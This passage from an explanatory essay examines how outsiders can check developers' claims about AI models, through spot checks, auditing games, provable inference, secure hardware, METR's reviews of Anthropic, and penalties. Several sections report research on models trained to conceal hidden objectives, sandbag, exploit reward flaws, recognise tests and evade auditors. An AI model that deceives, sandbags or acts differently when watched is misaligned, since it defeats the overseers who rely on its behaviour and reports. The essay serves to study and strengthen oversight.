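The last check is calibration, which means comparing the model's stated confidence with how often it is right. If it says it is 80% sure of each of 100 explanations, about 80 should be correct. Mayne and colleagues found in early experiments that explanations were more useful when the model expressed more confidence. Measuring calibration requires knowing the right answers, so this check is hardest to apply to hidden goals. Good calibration on simple factual questions also may not carry over to questions about the model's reasoning.

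### Evidence or a pointer

A reader can treat a model's self-explanation as evidence, believing a claim more because the model made it, or use it to find something worth testing. When Gemma misread the program, an AI investigator suggested that the parameter names were the cause. Renaming them would have tested that idea just as well if it had come from Gemma itself or from a source known to lie.

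Self-explanations are reasonable evidence in ordinary conditions, where they improve predictions on average. But a reader who distrusts the developer doubts that conditions are ordinary, since the model may have a reason to mislead or may have been trained to give a particular answer. Sometimes self-explanations are poor evidence even without such doubts. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour in free text, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations' confident, specific claims were often wrong. Someone who used the same explanations as pointers could have tested those claims and discarded the false ones.

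Pointers therefore depend much less on trust, for the same reason that police can act on a tip from a criminal. If they find stolen goods at the address, it doesn't matter whether the informant is honest. Suppose a company uses a model to screen suppliers, and its stated reason for rejecting one is a missing safety certificate. The company can add the certificate to the file, run the model 30 more times and count the rejections, without having to judge whether the model or its developer is honest.

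A pointer saves work only if it suggests something the checker would not have tried anyway. Karvonen and colleagues reported that, in four published cases where natural language autoencoders had helped researchers find the cause of odd behaviour, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Self-explanations may often be just as easy to guess. They can also lead a checker away from the important cause, since a deceptive model could name genuine but harmless influences and every test would confirm what it said. The company in the example should therefore vary things the model did not mention, such as the supplier's country, as well as those it did.

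The model's "no" in the original example is a poor pointer because it doesn't identify anything to remove. An outsider could still make the denial testable by asking the model to predict whether it would answer differently if the prompt said that nobody was recording the conversation, or if the user seemed unable to check the answer. On questions of this form, the models that Karvonen and colleagues trained to predict their own behaviour did about as well as a more capable outside model.

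The outsider could then run the altered prompts and compare the results with the predictions. If the answer changed after the model said it would stay the same, that would be strong evidence against the model's denial. If the predictions kept coming true, the model would build a record of describing itself accurately, though only on questions that outsiders can test. A deceptive model could build the same record by telling the truth whenever it expected someone to check.

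## Checks that do not depend on the source's honesty

A developer can rig a test only if it knows what the test will be while it still has time to prepare. A receiver can prevent this by choosing what to test only after the developer has committed to something it cannot change later, such as a particular model or a list of claims. A developer with many false claims would then need luck to pass, though one whose claims are true would lose nothing, since it has no need to prepare.

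### How many checks are enough

Suppose the developer in the example publishes a very long list of claims about its model, each about how the model's answers will change if someone suppresses a particular component. A reader picks *n* of the claims at random and tests them. If a tenth of the claims are false, each check passes with probability 0.9, so all *n* checks pass with probability 0.9ⁿ. That is about 0.12 for 20 checks and just under 0.01 for 44.

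| Share of claims that are false | Probability that 20 checks all pass | 44 checks | 459 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.12 | 0.0097 | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.0099 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.63 |

The effect of passing these checks hardly depends on how likely the developer is to be honest, unlike the effect of an all-clear in the earlier calculations. If the tests make no errors, a completely true list always passes 44 checks, and a list with a tenth of its claims false passes less than 1% of the time, whoever wrote it. Passing all 44 therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 103 in favor of the completely true list, compared with 1.52 for the developer's unchecked announcement.

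Random checks are much less likely to catch a rare lie. A developer might need only one false claim to hide a dangerous mechanism, and 44 checks would miss a single false claim among 10,000 more than 99% of the time.

The arithmetic also fails if the reader doesn't choose at random, or if the developer learns the choice before it commits to its claims. If readers always test the claims in the summary, the developer only has to get those right. If it knows the choice in advance, it can correct the chosen claims and be certain to pass. The developer must therefore commit first, in a way it can't later change. A common way to do this is to publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one number in the model changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

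The original announcement, "We found no mechanism for deceiving users", contains no set of predictions that a reader could sample. To make it checkable, the developer would have to replace it with many predictions that could fail. Successful checks would support those predictions, but the reader would still have to judge whether the predictions, if true, show that the model is safe.

### Repeating the work on released weights

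Outsiders also need a model to test. The developer can provide one most simply by publishing the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone with enough computing power can then repeat the analysis with prompts, layers and tools of their choice. Publishing also commits the developer to that version of the weights, because the developer cannot alter the copies on other people's machines.

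Released weights also let critics run new tests, as Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel did when they added a condition to the introspection test. A successful replication on an open model shows that a method works on that model, but it only indirectly supports a claim about a closed one.

Replication shows that a finding holds for the published weights, without anyone having to trust the developer. It does not correct mistakes in the method, and outsiders still cannot tell whether the developer's website runs those same weights.

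### Searching for flaws that someone has planted

Researchers can measure how often a method misses things by testing it on a model in which they have planted something. Repeating an analysis of an ordinary model cannot show this, because nobody knows what the model contains. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used invented documents to teach a model about made-up flaws in the software that scores a model's answers during training. They trained the model to exploit these flaws, and then to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that could examine its weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

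Three successes in four attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%, and the same teams can't repeat the test once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start each attempt without knowing the answer. Its 56 models cover every combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training a model not to confess. One of the behaviours was flattering users, and another was giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

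The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with an ordinary chat window and 58.0% with the best tool, which used another AI model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. This tool did not look inside the suspect model.

Tools that examined the model's internals did less well. On the models that were easiest to audit, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the rate by almost four percentage points. A sparse autoencoder did help the agent identify one model's bias against AI regulation, which it found in eight of 16 attempts, compared with one of 16 by chatting. But two tools that didn't use internals reached 15 of 16. The agent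 often failed to guess correctly from relevant internal evidence, or wasted effort on false leads. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the tools.

Success rates like these can supply the error rate missing from the fabrication finding. Suppose a reader initially thinks a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, trusts the developer to be honest, and assumes the developer's method wrongly flags 5% of safe models. How much an all-clear should raise the reader's confidence then depends on what share of hidden behaviours the method finds.

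| Source of the success rate | Hidden behaviours found | Probability of safety after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams in the 2025 game | 75% | 0.79 |
| AI agent with its best tool | 58.0% | 0.69 |
| AI agent with a chat window | 35.5% | 0.60 |
| AI agent on the hardest models, average of all tools | 22.2% | 0.55 |

The 5% is a guess, because every model in both studies had something to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included some harmless models, and its results were much worse. Researchers led by the UK AI Security Institute looked for models that were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability. They classified one of five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. When they were also allowed to train the models, they got two right. A method that flags harmless models as often as sandbagging ones provides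 no evidence either way.

For a game to work as a check on a developer, an outsider should plant the flaws, mix in some harmless copies, and keep the answers secret until the developer's team has submitted its own. If the developer does this internally, readers have to trust its claim that the team did not know the answers.

METR raised a more basic objection in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), after Anthropic had cited the 2025 game as evidence that it could detect dangerous goals. METR was not surprised that auditors, especially those with the training data, had caught behaviour so "broad, common, easily-triggered and surprising". It doubted that one could infer much from the result about rarer or more sophisticated misalignment. METR considered this a minor issue and agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low.

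Some of the behaviours in AuditBench are subtler, which answers part of the objection. But Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planting a behaviour changes a small and readable part of a model, so it may be easier to find than one that arises more diffusely. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which studied models with planted biases in clinical tasks, found that how much tools revealed about a bias correlated with the model's performance in other respects, negatively for some gender biases and positively for some racial ones. A method's success rate therefore depends partly on how the behaviour was planted.

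Planted flaws could also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues note that their models were trained directly to hide their abilities, as a malicious developer's might be, and that a model that started hiding its abilities by accident might be easier to catch. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) prove that, for some kinds of network, whoever trains a model can plant behaviour that no efficient inspection will find, even with full access to the model.

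### Proving which model answered

A company may run a good search on one model and then sell another, and customers of a closed model cannot compare the two. Cryptography offers a way to compare them without publishing the weights. According to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a server has to prove that its reply follows from the customer's prompt, a set of weights fixed by a public commitment, and a random seed that the server did not choose. The seed determines the model's random choices among likely next words.

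Such a proof also relies on commitment and random checks, but it must catch a single error among a very large number of steps. The server first fixes a record of the intermediate numbers in its computation. For a text of 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words) and a model with 32 billion parameters, Solberg's record holds about 600 billion numbers. One wrong number could change the reply, and checking 44 numbers at random would almost certainly miss it.

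The server therefore encodes the record as a polynomial, in a way that spreads any error almost everywhere. A record of 2⁴⁰ numbers, for instance, becomes a polynomial in 40 variables. If two records differ in even one number, the probability that their polynomials agree at a randomly chosen point is at most

40 ÷ 2¹²⁴,

where 2¹²⁴ is roughly the number of values that each variable can take. This is less than one in 10³⁵. The full procedure has many other steps, and Solberg puts its error at 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹. The checker does not have to be present to choose the points. The server calculates them from a fingerprint of the record it has just fixed, so it cannot know them in advance, and anyone can verify them later.

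Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve in November. A provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it, without revealing the weights. The developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports the costs:

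| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the model | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Producing a proof | About 72 times the GPU time of ordinary use, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |
| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Checking a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |

This is slow, but much faster than before. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described the best methods of this kind as thousands of times slower than ordinary use. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as ordinary use, but its proofs are larger and gradually leak the weights, so it suits only open models.

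Spot checks could further reduce the computing needed. If a customer demanded proofs for one reply in a thousand, picked at random after the provider had sent all the replies, the proofs would add about 5% to the computing at Sable's rate. If the provider had secretly used a cheaper model for a tenth of the replies, 44 such proofs would have a 99% chance of exposing the substitution.

That calculation requires proofs that cover whole replies, as Sable's do. According to Solberg, a standard FlashProve proof checks only one token, and the system does not check the random choices among words. If someone cuts a reply short, the shortened version still passes as a complete reply. Pogorelec adds that FlashProve's developers do not promise that their paper, their computer-checked protocol and the code that runs all match.

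Both systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, which slightly changes the model. In FlashProve, the top prediction for the next token differs from the original model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. In Sable, it differs at 13.7%. A developer that studied the original model would have to repeat its analysis on the whole-number version, which is the one the proofs cover.

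Some companies that offer such proofs don't make their own claims easy to check. The consultancy noze found in *Cryptographic proofs over inference* that, as of 12 August 2026, outsiders could not re-run the benchmarks behind the published speeds of Attestable, a rival system. FlashProve and Sable have published their code.

A commitment to the weights would be useful for interpretability reports even if customers rarely asked for proofs. If the developer could prove that an analysis, a safety test and today's replies all used the same committed weights, readers would know that the results applied to the model they were using, not to an early snapshot like the one in the fabrication finding.

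Researchers have started to apply proofs to tests and analyses as well as replies. South, Camuto and colleagues noted in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) that end users must normally take a developer's test results "at face value", and developed a way to attach proofs to them. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) lets a provider prove selected properties of its model and training data while keeping both secret. Yadav's *ExpProof* applies the idea to explanations produced by a version of LIME, one of the methods that Bordt and colleagues compared. A bank could then prove that it had computed an applicant's explanation from its confidential model in the agreed way. The analyses in these demonstrations were much simpler than a search for deceptive mechanisms in a large language model.

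### Running an agreed analysis on private weights

Secure hardware offers a more practical way to run a large analysis on a closed model. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from a workshop held by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes features of modern processors, including some AI chips, that can show which software is running on them. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the processor. An outsider can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the one expected for the program both sides agreed to run.

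In the example, an outside researcher could write the analysis, and the developer could load its weights into a protected area of the machine. The processor would run the analysis there and release only the results. The researcher would never see the weights, and the developer could not substitute a different program. The researcher could also choose the prompts and layers after the developer had committed to the weights, which would prevent the developer from publishing only its most favourable analyses.

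The researcher now has to trust the hardware instead of the developer's account. The chip's manufacturer has less reason than the developer to lie about this model, although the developer may be one of its customers. Physical attacks are a greater worry, since the developer may own the machine and be able to open it. noze points out that Nvidia's guarantee for the H100, a widely used AI chip, does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. A cryptographic proof avoids this weakness but costs dozens of times as much as running the model.

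Both techniques certify which computation was run, but not what its result means. Suppose the agreed analysis runs a deception probe on 10,000 prompts and the probe flags none of them. A proof or a signed result would rule out that the developer invented the score, switched models or dropped inconvenient prompts. It would not show that the probe responds to deception, or that any of the prompts would have led the model to deceive. Similarly, a certified run of the natural language autoencoder on the browser game would not show whether the model was aware of inventing anything.

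### Whether the explanation is still needed

An outsider who can test a model freely may not need the developer's explanation. Bordt and colleagues made this point about models that decide on loans, and others have made it about AI in general. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argued that being able to run a model at will is necessary and sufficient for judging whether to trust it, while interpretability is neither. On this view, trusting a model means expecting it to do a specified job, and the best evidence is its performance on many samples of that job. Heart patients, for example, check their own pulse after getting a pacemaker and gradually stop as it keeps working, without needing to learn how the device works.

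*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about deploying AI systems and rejects the demand that someone first explain their internals. Hospitals let surgeons operate based on examinations, supervised practice and monitored results, without requiring a theory of how the surgeon's mind works. The paper argues that internal evidence is unnecessary where others can check the outputs independently, and insufficient where nobody monitors the system or can withdraw it. It cites a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between detecting hazards in a model's internal representations and addressing them in its outputs, so knowing what the model represented internally did not make its advice safe.

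The objection is convincing for narrow jobs with frequent and visible results. A company that uses a model to sort invoices can compare several thousand of its decisions with the correct ones and ignore the system card. The objection is much less convincing for deception. If a model deceives users in one conversation in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and would then have to recognise it. If the model deceives people only in a situation that testers never create, testing will not reveal it.

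A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Konrad and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 0.83 at telling test transcripts from real ones. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. They accept that looking inside a model can reveal failures that benchmarks miss, and object only to letting it decide the matter alone. Shen likewise accepts that when nobody can sample the relevant situations beforehand, people have to infer how the model will behave, and that interpretability can help them do so with less data.

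Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, state the limits of advance testing formally. Suppose a safe system and a harmful one would leave exactly the same record before release. Any rule that looks only at the record must then treat both alike. If the rule declines to decide with probability *r*, its chance of error in at least one of the two cases is no lower than

(1 − *r*) ÷ 2.

A rule that declines to give a verdict 20% of the time would therefore be wrong about one of them at least 40% of the time, whatever analysis it uses.

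Internal evidence can help if it makes the safe and harmful models' records differ, for example when a search finds a trigger that only the harmful model contains. If the models are identical and the harm depends on who uses them after release, as in Behera and Payal's main example, internal evidence cannot help and someone has to collect results from actual use, which can be slow for rare events. In simulations with 18 combinations of rarity, missing data and effect size, their monitor could reliably separate safe systems from harmful ones within 20,000 observations in only four.

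Internal evidence is most useful when it reveals something, such as a component sensitive to the year 2024, because any customer can then test for it. A search that finds nothing gives customers no such test. With enough effort, they can check that the search took place and covered the right model, but its value as evidence of safety still depends on how often the method finds flaws that exist.

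## Auditors, penalties and reputation

A customer can test how a model behaves, but cannot question the engineers who trained it or read the transcripts that its developer left out of a report. An outside auditor can sometimes do both. The customer then relies on the auditor's word instead of the developer's, and needs some reason to think the auditor is competent and independent. With penalties and reputation, the customer still relies on the developer's word, but the developer has more reason not to lie.

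### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In October 2025 it examined the company's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR read the unredacted report and then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its own conclusions would depend on. For example, it asked the company to confirm that it had not trained the model to hide a dangerous ability, that it had not directly rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought, and that it knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

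A checklist makes selective disclosure harder, because a company that is asked directly about an awkward fact has to admit it, refuse to answer or lie.

Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction mattered because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to keep them out of its written reasoning, which monitors read. METR prompted the correction by asking a question, not by finding the error in data. Similarly, in August 2026, Anthropic was gathering material for METR when it noticed the transcripts that its search for break-ins had missed.

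METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had managed to interview only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. If one employee in ten knew of a discrepancy, and METR picked people at random who then spoke frankly, one interview would have a 10% chance of revealing it and fifteen would have a 79% chance. But volunteers are not a random sample, and employees who know of a discrepancy may be less likely to come forward.

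Later reviews were more critical. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests. It published reviews of both the original text and the planned revision, as it had done in March for a report on sabotage (METR, 2026). This let readers see what was wrong with the first version even after Anthropic had corrected it.

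The October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues covered Anthropic's August risk report. They thought the risk from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did. Someone who read only the public report would have had too much confidence in the monitoring and could not have known that from the report.

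METR had much better access for its next assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

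METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version of the August risk report said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

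### Who could veto or redact

An auditor's access is of limited use to the public if the company decides what the auditor may publish. Anthropic's rights over publication differed between the reviews.

| Review | What Anthropic could do before publication | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Check the text for confidential information, under a nondisclosure agreement | Made no changes |
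| October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Redacted nothing, though METR made minor changes after its feedback |
| November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative |

A veto can distort what readers learn even if every published review is unaltered, because readers never see the reviews a company blocked. Under the theory of unravelling, they should count a missing review against the company, but they can do so only if they know that somebody wrote it.

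In November, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk, and said it was withholding confidential details that might help competitors develop AI faster. This reason is believable because the assessment was about how Anthropic speeds up its research. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers could not choose between these themselves, so they had to rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

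Redaction on this scale is avoidable. Four companies, including Anthropic, took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of them had redacted anything important to its conclusions.

### Whether METR is independent

In September 2026, Amodei promised in an essay to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, "employee-like" access, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, said flatly that it is not.

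Gyges thinks the most serious objection is that METR is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts people from AI laboratories. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw. METR also accepts free use of AI companies' models, their main product, though it refuses their cash. Ten million dollars of its recent funding came through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which had received the money from Coefficient Giving. That foundation's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

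Gyges also pointed out that METR had only about 35 employees, most of whom probably did not evaluate models, while Anthropic had thousands. Anthropic could also stop working with METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

Anthropic changed some of the terms a month later. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the promised access had begun and set out what the company expects of evaluators, including that they hold no shares in it and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. According to the article, Anthropic gave up its veto and may demand redactions only in narrow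 categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

These terms cover access and publication, but they do not make METR a regulator or loosen its social ties. They also may not have applied to the November assessment, which started in August and which Anthropic could still redact much more broadly. The amount of evidence left unredacted in later reviews will help show whether the promise has been kept.

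METR's published record is a better answer to Gyges than the terms are. METR called Anthropic's risk report far from adequate, which is evidence of independence because an auditor that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to say so. Anthropic gave METR more access after the criticism in May. However, in every review named here, the reviewers also agreed that the risk was low, the conclusion that matters most to the company. Nobody has yet seen what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

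*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which METR also evaluates, will pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. When it announced this, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. A field experiment in India supports that view.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported the results to the state regulator. Auditors who reported violations could expect to lose clients.

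*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested a different arrangement over two years with 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated the auditors' measurements at a random selection of plants soon after the audits. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

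Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the limits. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly in the new one, so hiring better people does not fully explain the improvement. Plants in the new system then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

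The experiment changed several things at once, including random assignment, repeat measurements and central payment, so it cannot show how well any of these would work without the others. All three would be useful in auditing AI developers, but METR's arrangement with Anthropic includes little of them.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR at Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Random assignment | Anthropic, with METR's agreement |
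| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | Outside funders, though Anthropic supplies free use of its models |
| Who checks the auditor's findings? | Hardly anyone | Technicians who repeat a random selection | Readers, as far as redactions allow |
| What does accuracy earn? | Possibly fewer clients | Higher pay, in the second year | A better reputation |

Accenture's arrangement is closer to the old Gujarati system, at least in who pays. Its evaluators may have less reason to lie, because a large consultancy has other clients and a reputation to protect, whereas the Gujarati auditors depended on local factories for their work. But the trial shows how badly an audit market can fail when the companies under inspection pay the auditors, even though anyone with the right instrument could have proved the readings wrong.

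Two technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, which they can compare with a legal limit. No comparable instrument exists for a model's hidden aims, and honest teams who search a model for deception may disagree about what they found and how much would be too much. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works with METR, doubts that auditors can yet do much "verifying". Cotra argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and would rather see outside investigators produce more evidence of their own. Repeat measurements would therefore work best on narrow questions with countable answers, such as how many planted flaws the developer's tools missed.

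### When a penalty makes a statement credible

A reader can believe a statement from a developer they dislike if lying would be bad for business. In the simplest version, a company that cares only about money will tell the truth if

probability of being caught × penalty > gain from lying.

Suppose a developer with revenue of $500 million a year finds a mechanism for deception in its model just before launch. Admitting this would delay the launch by a month and cost about $42 million in sales. If the company thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught in a lie, the penalty has to exceed $420 million to keep it honest. If the chance were 50%, the penalty would only have to exceed $84 million. Being caught means that someone discovers the lie and proves it to whoever imposes the penalty, both of which are difficult when the claim is about the inside of a model.

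The reader also has to know that the condition holds. A secret investigation might frighten the company into honesty without giving outsiders a reason to believe what the company says.

Even a penalty that deterred all lying would not make a developer's all-clear very strong evidence. In the earlier calculation, the all-clear raised the reader's probability that the model was safe from 0.5 to 0.60. If a penalty made half of all dishonest developers report truthfully, the same all-clear would raise it to 0.67. If the penalty made all of them report truthfully, the probability would reach only 0.76, because the penalty would not improve the developers' tools, and honest developers would still clear 30% of unsafe models.

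Punishing only deliberate lies may discourage companies from looking for deceptive mechanisms, because a company that never looks can truthfully say that it knows of none. Punishing every false statement, including honest mistakes, would remove this excuse, but cautious companies might then stop publishing findings. Lawmakers can partly avoid these problems by requiring particular tests as well as punishing lies about the results.

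### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the largest models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead people about whether they follow it. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

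The announcement in the example might not be covered. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk mainly by the size of the harm, which must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A model that misleads customers about the weather, or even about their investments, would not usually meet this definition. A false claim that a model could not escape its developer's control would give the attorney general a much stronger case. The good-faith exemption also protects a developer that searched with poor tools and honestly reported finding nothing, if relying on those tools was reasonable.

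Where the law does apply, the fine is too small to satisfy the condition above. One million dollars is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and only 0.002% for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. Even if the state caught every lie, a single fine of this size would deter only lies worth less than $1 million. The state could treat several false statements as separate violations, but in the example it would need 42 of them, all certain to be proved, for the fines to match the cost of a month's delay.

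New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets the same revenue threshold. According to Governor Kathy Hochul's December 2025 announcement of the law, the attorney general can sue large developers for making false statements or failing to file reports. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The higher penalty is at most 0.6% of a large developer's revenue.

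These laws may do more by making lies easier to discover. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and many people inside a company may know that a public claim is false. If 50 employees knew, and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 39%. Large developers may redact their published documents for reasons such as protecting trade secrets and public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions. California also requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, and New York requires it within 72 hours.

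Illinois went further with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. That requirement answers Gyges's complaint that a company can opt out of oversight. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that how much the audits reveal will depend heavily on who selects and pays the auditors, and on whether anyone repeats their work.

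Better detection deters lying only if the penalty is worse than a $1 million fine. General laws against fraud can be much harsher. Volkswagen's $2.8 billion criminal penalty came from charges of conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements, not from a special law on test results. Investors and business customers who relied on a false safety claim might also sue. But large penalties don't always deter companies. Volkswagen kept up its deception for about a decade despite the risk, and its managers may have thought that nobody would measure a car's exhaust on the road.

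### Reputation as a repeated game

A company that expects to publish many more reports has another reason to be honest, because readers who catch it lying may stop believing it. Economists model this as a repeated game. Suppose that being trusted is worth *T* to a developer each year, and that one lie would gain it *G*. With probability *p*, readers discover the lie within the year and never trust the company again. The developer values next year's money at *δ* times this year's, where *δ* is less than one. A lie does not pay if

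*G* < *p* × *δT* ÷ (1 − *δ*).

The last part of this formula is the present value of the trust the developer would lose. If trust is worth $100 million a year and *δ* is 0.9, that value is $900 million. With a 50% chance of discovery, the expected loss is $450 million, so the developer would not tell a lie worth less than that. This is a far stronger deterrent than the fine in any of the state laws.

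The same formula shows when reputation fails to deter lying. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the developer would resist only lies worth less than $45 million. A false claim that a model has no hidden mechanism may never be discovered, so reputation protects readers least on claims that are hardest to check. A developer that cares mainly about the near future is also harder to deter. If *δ* falls to 0.5, perhaps because the company is close to bankruptcy or believes that the next two years will decide who leads the industry, the value of future trust drops from $900 million to $100 million. *T* may also be small to begin with, because customers who want the most capable model might keep buying it from a company they consider dishonest.

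Readers also have to agree on what counts as a betrayal. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 dispute between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin's complaints included a revised safety policy that dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also cited a letter to Congress, later retracted in part, that blamed the models' break-ins on a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better but defended the policy change as necessary flexibility. He then listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, such as strict biological safeguards, a delayed release and support for California's SB 53.

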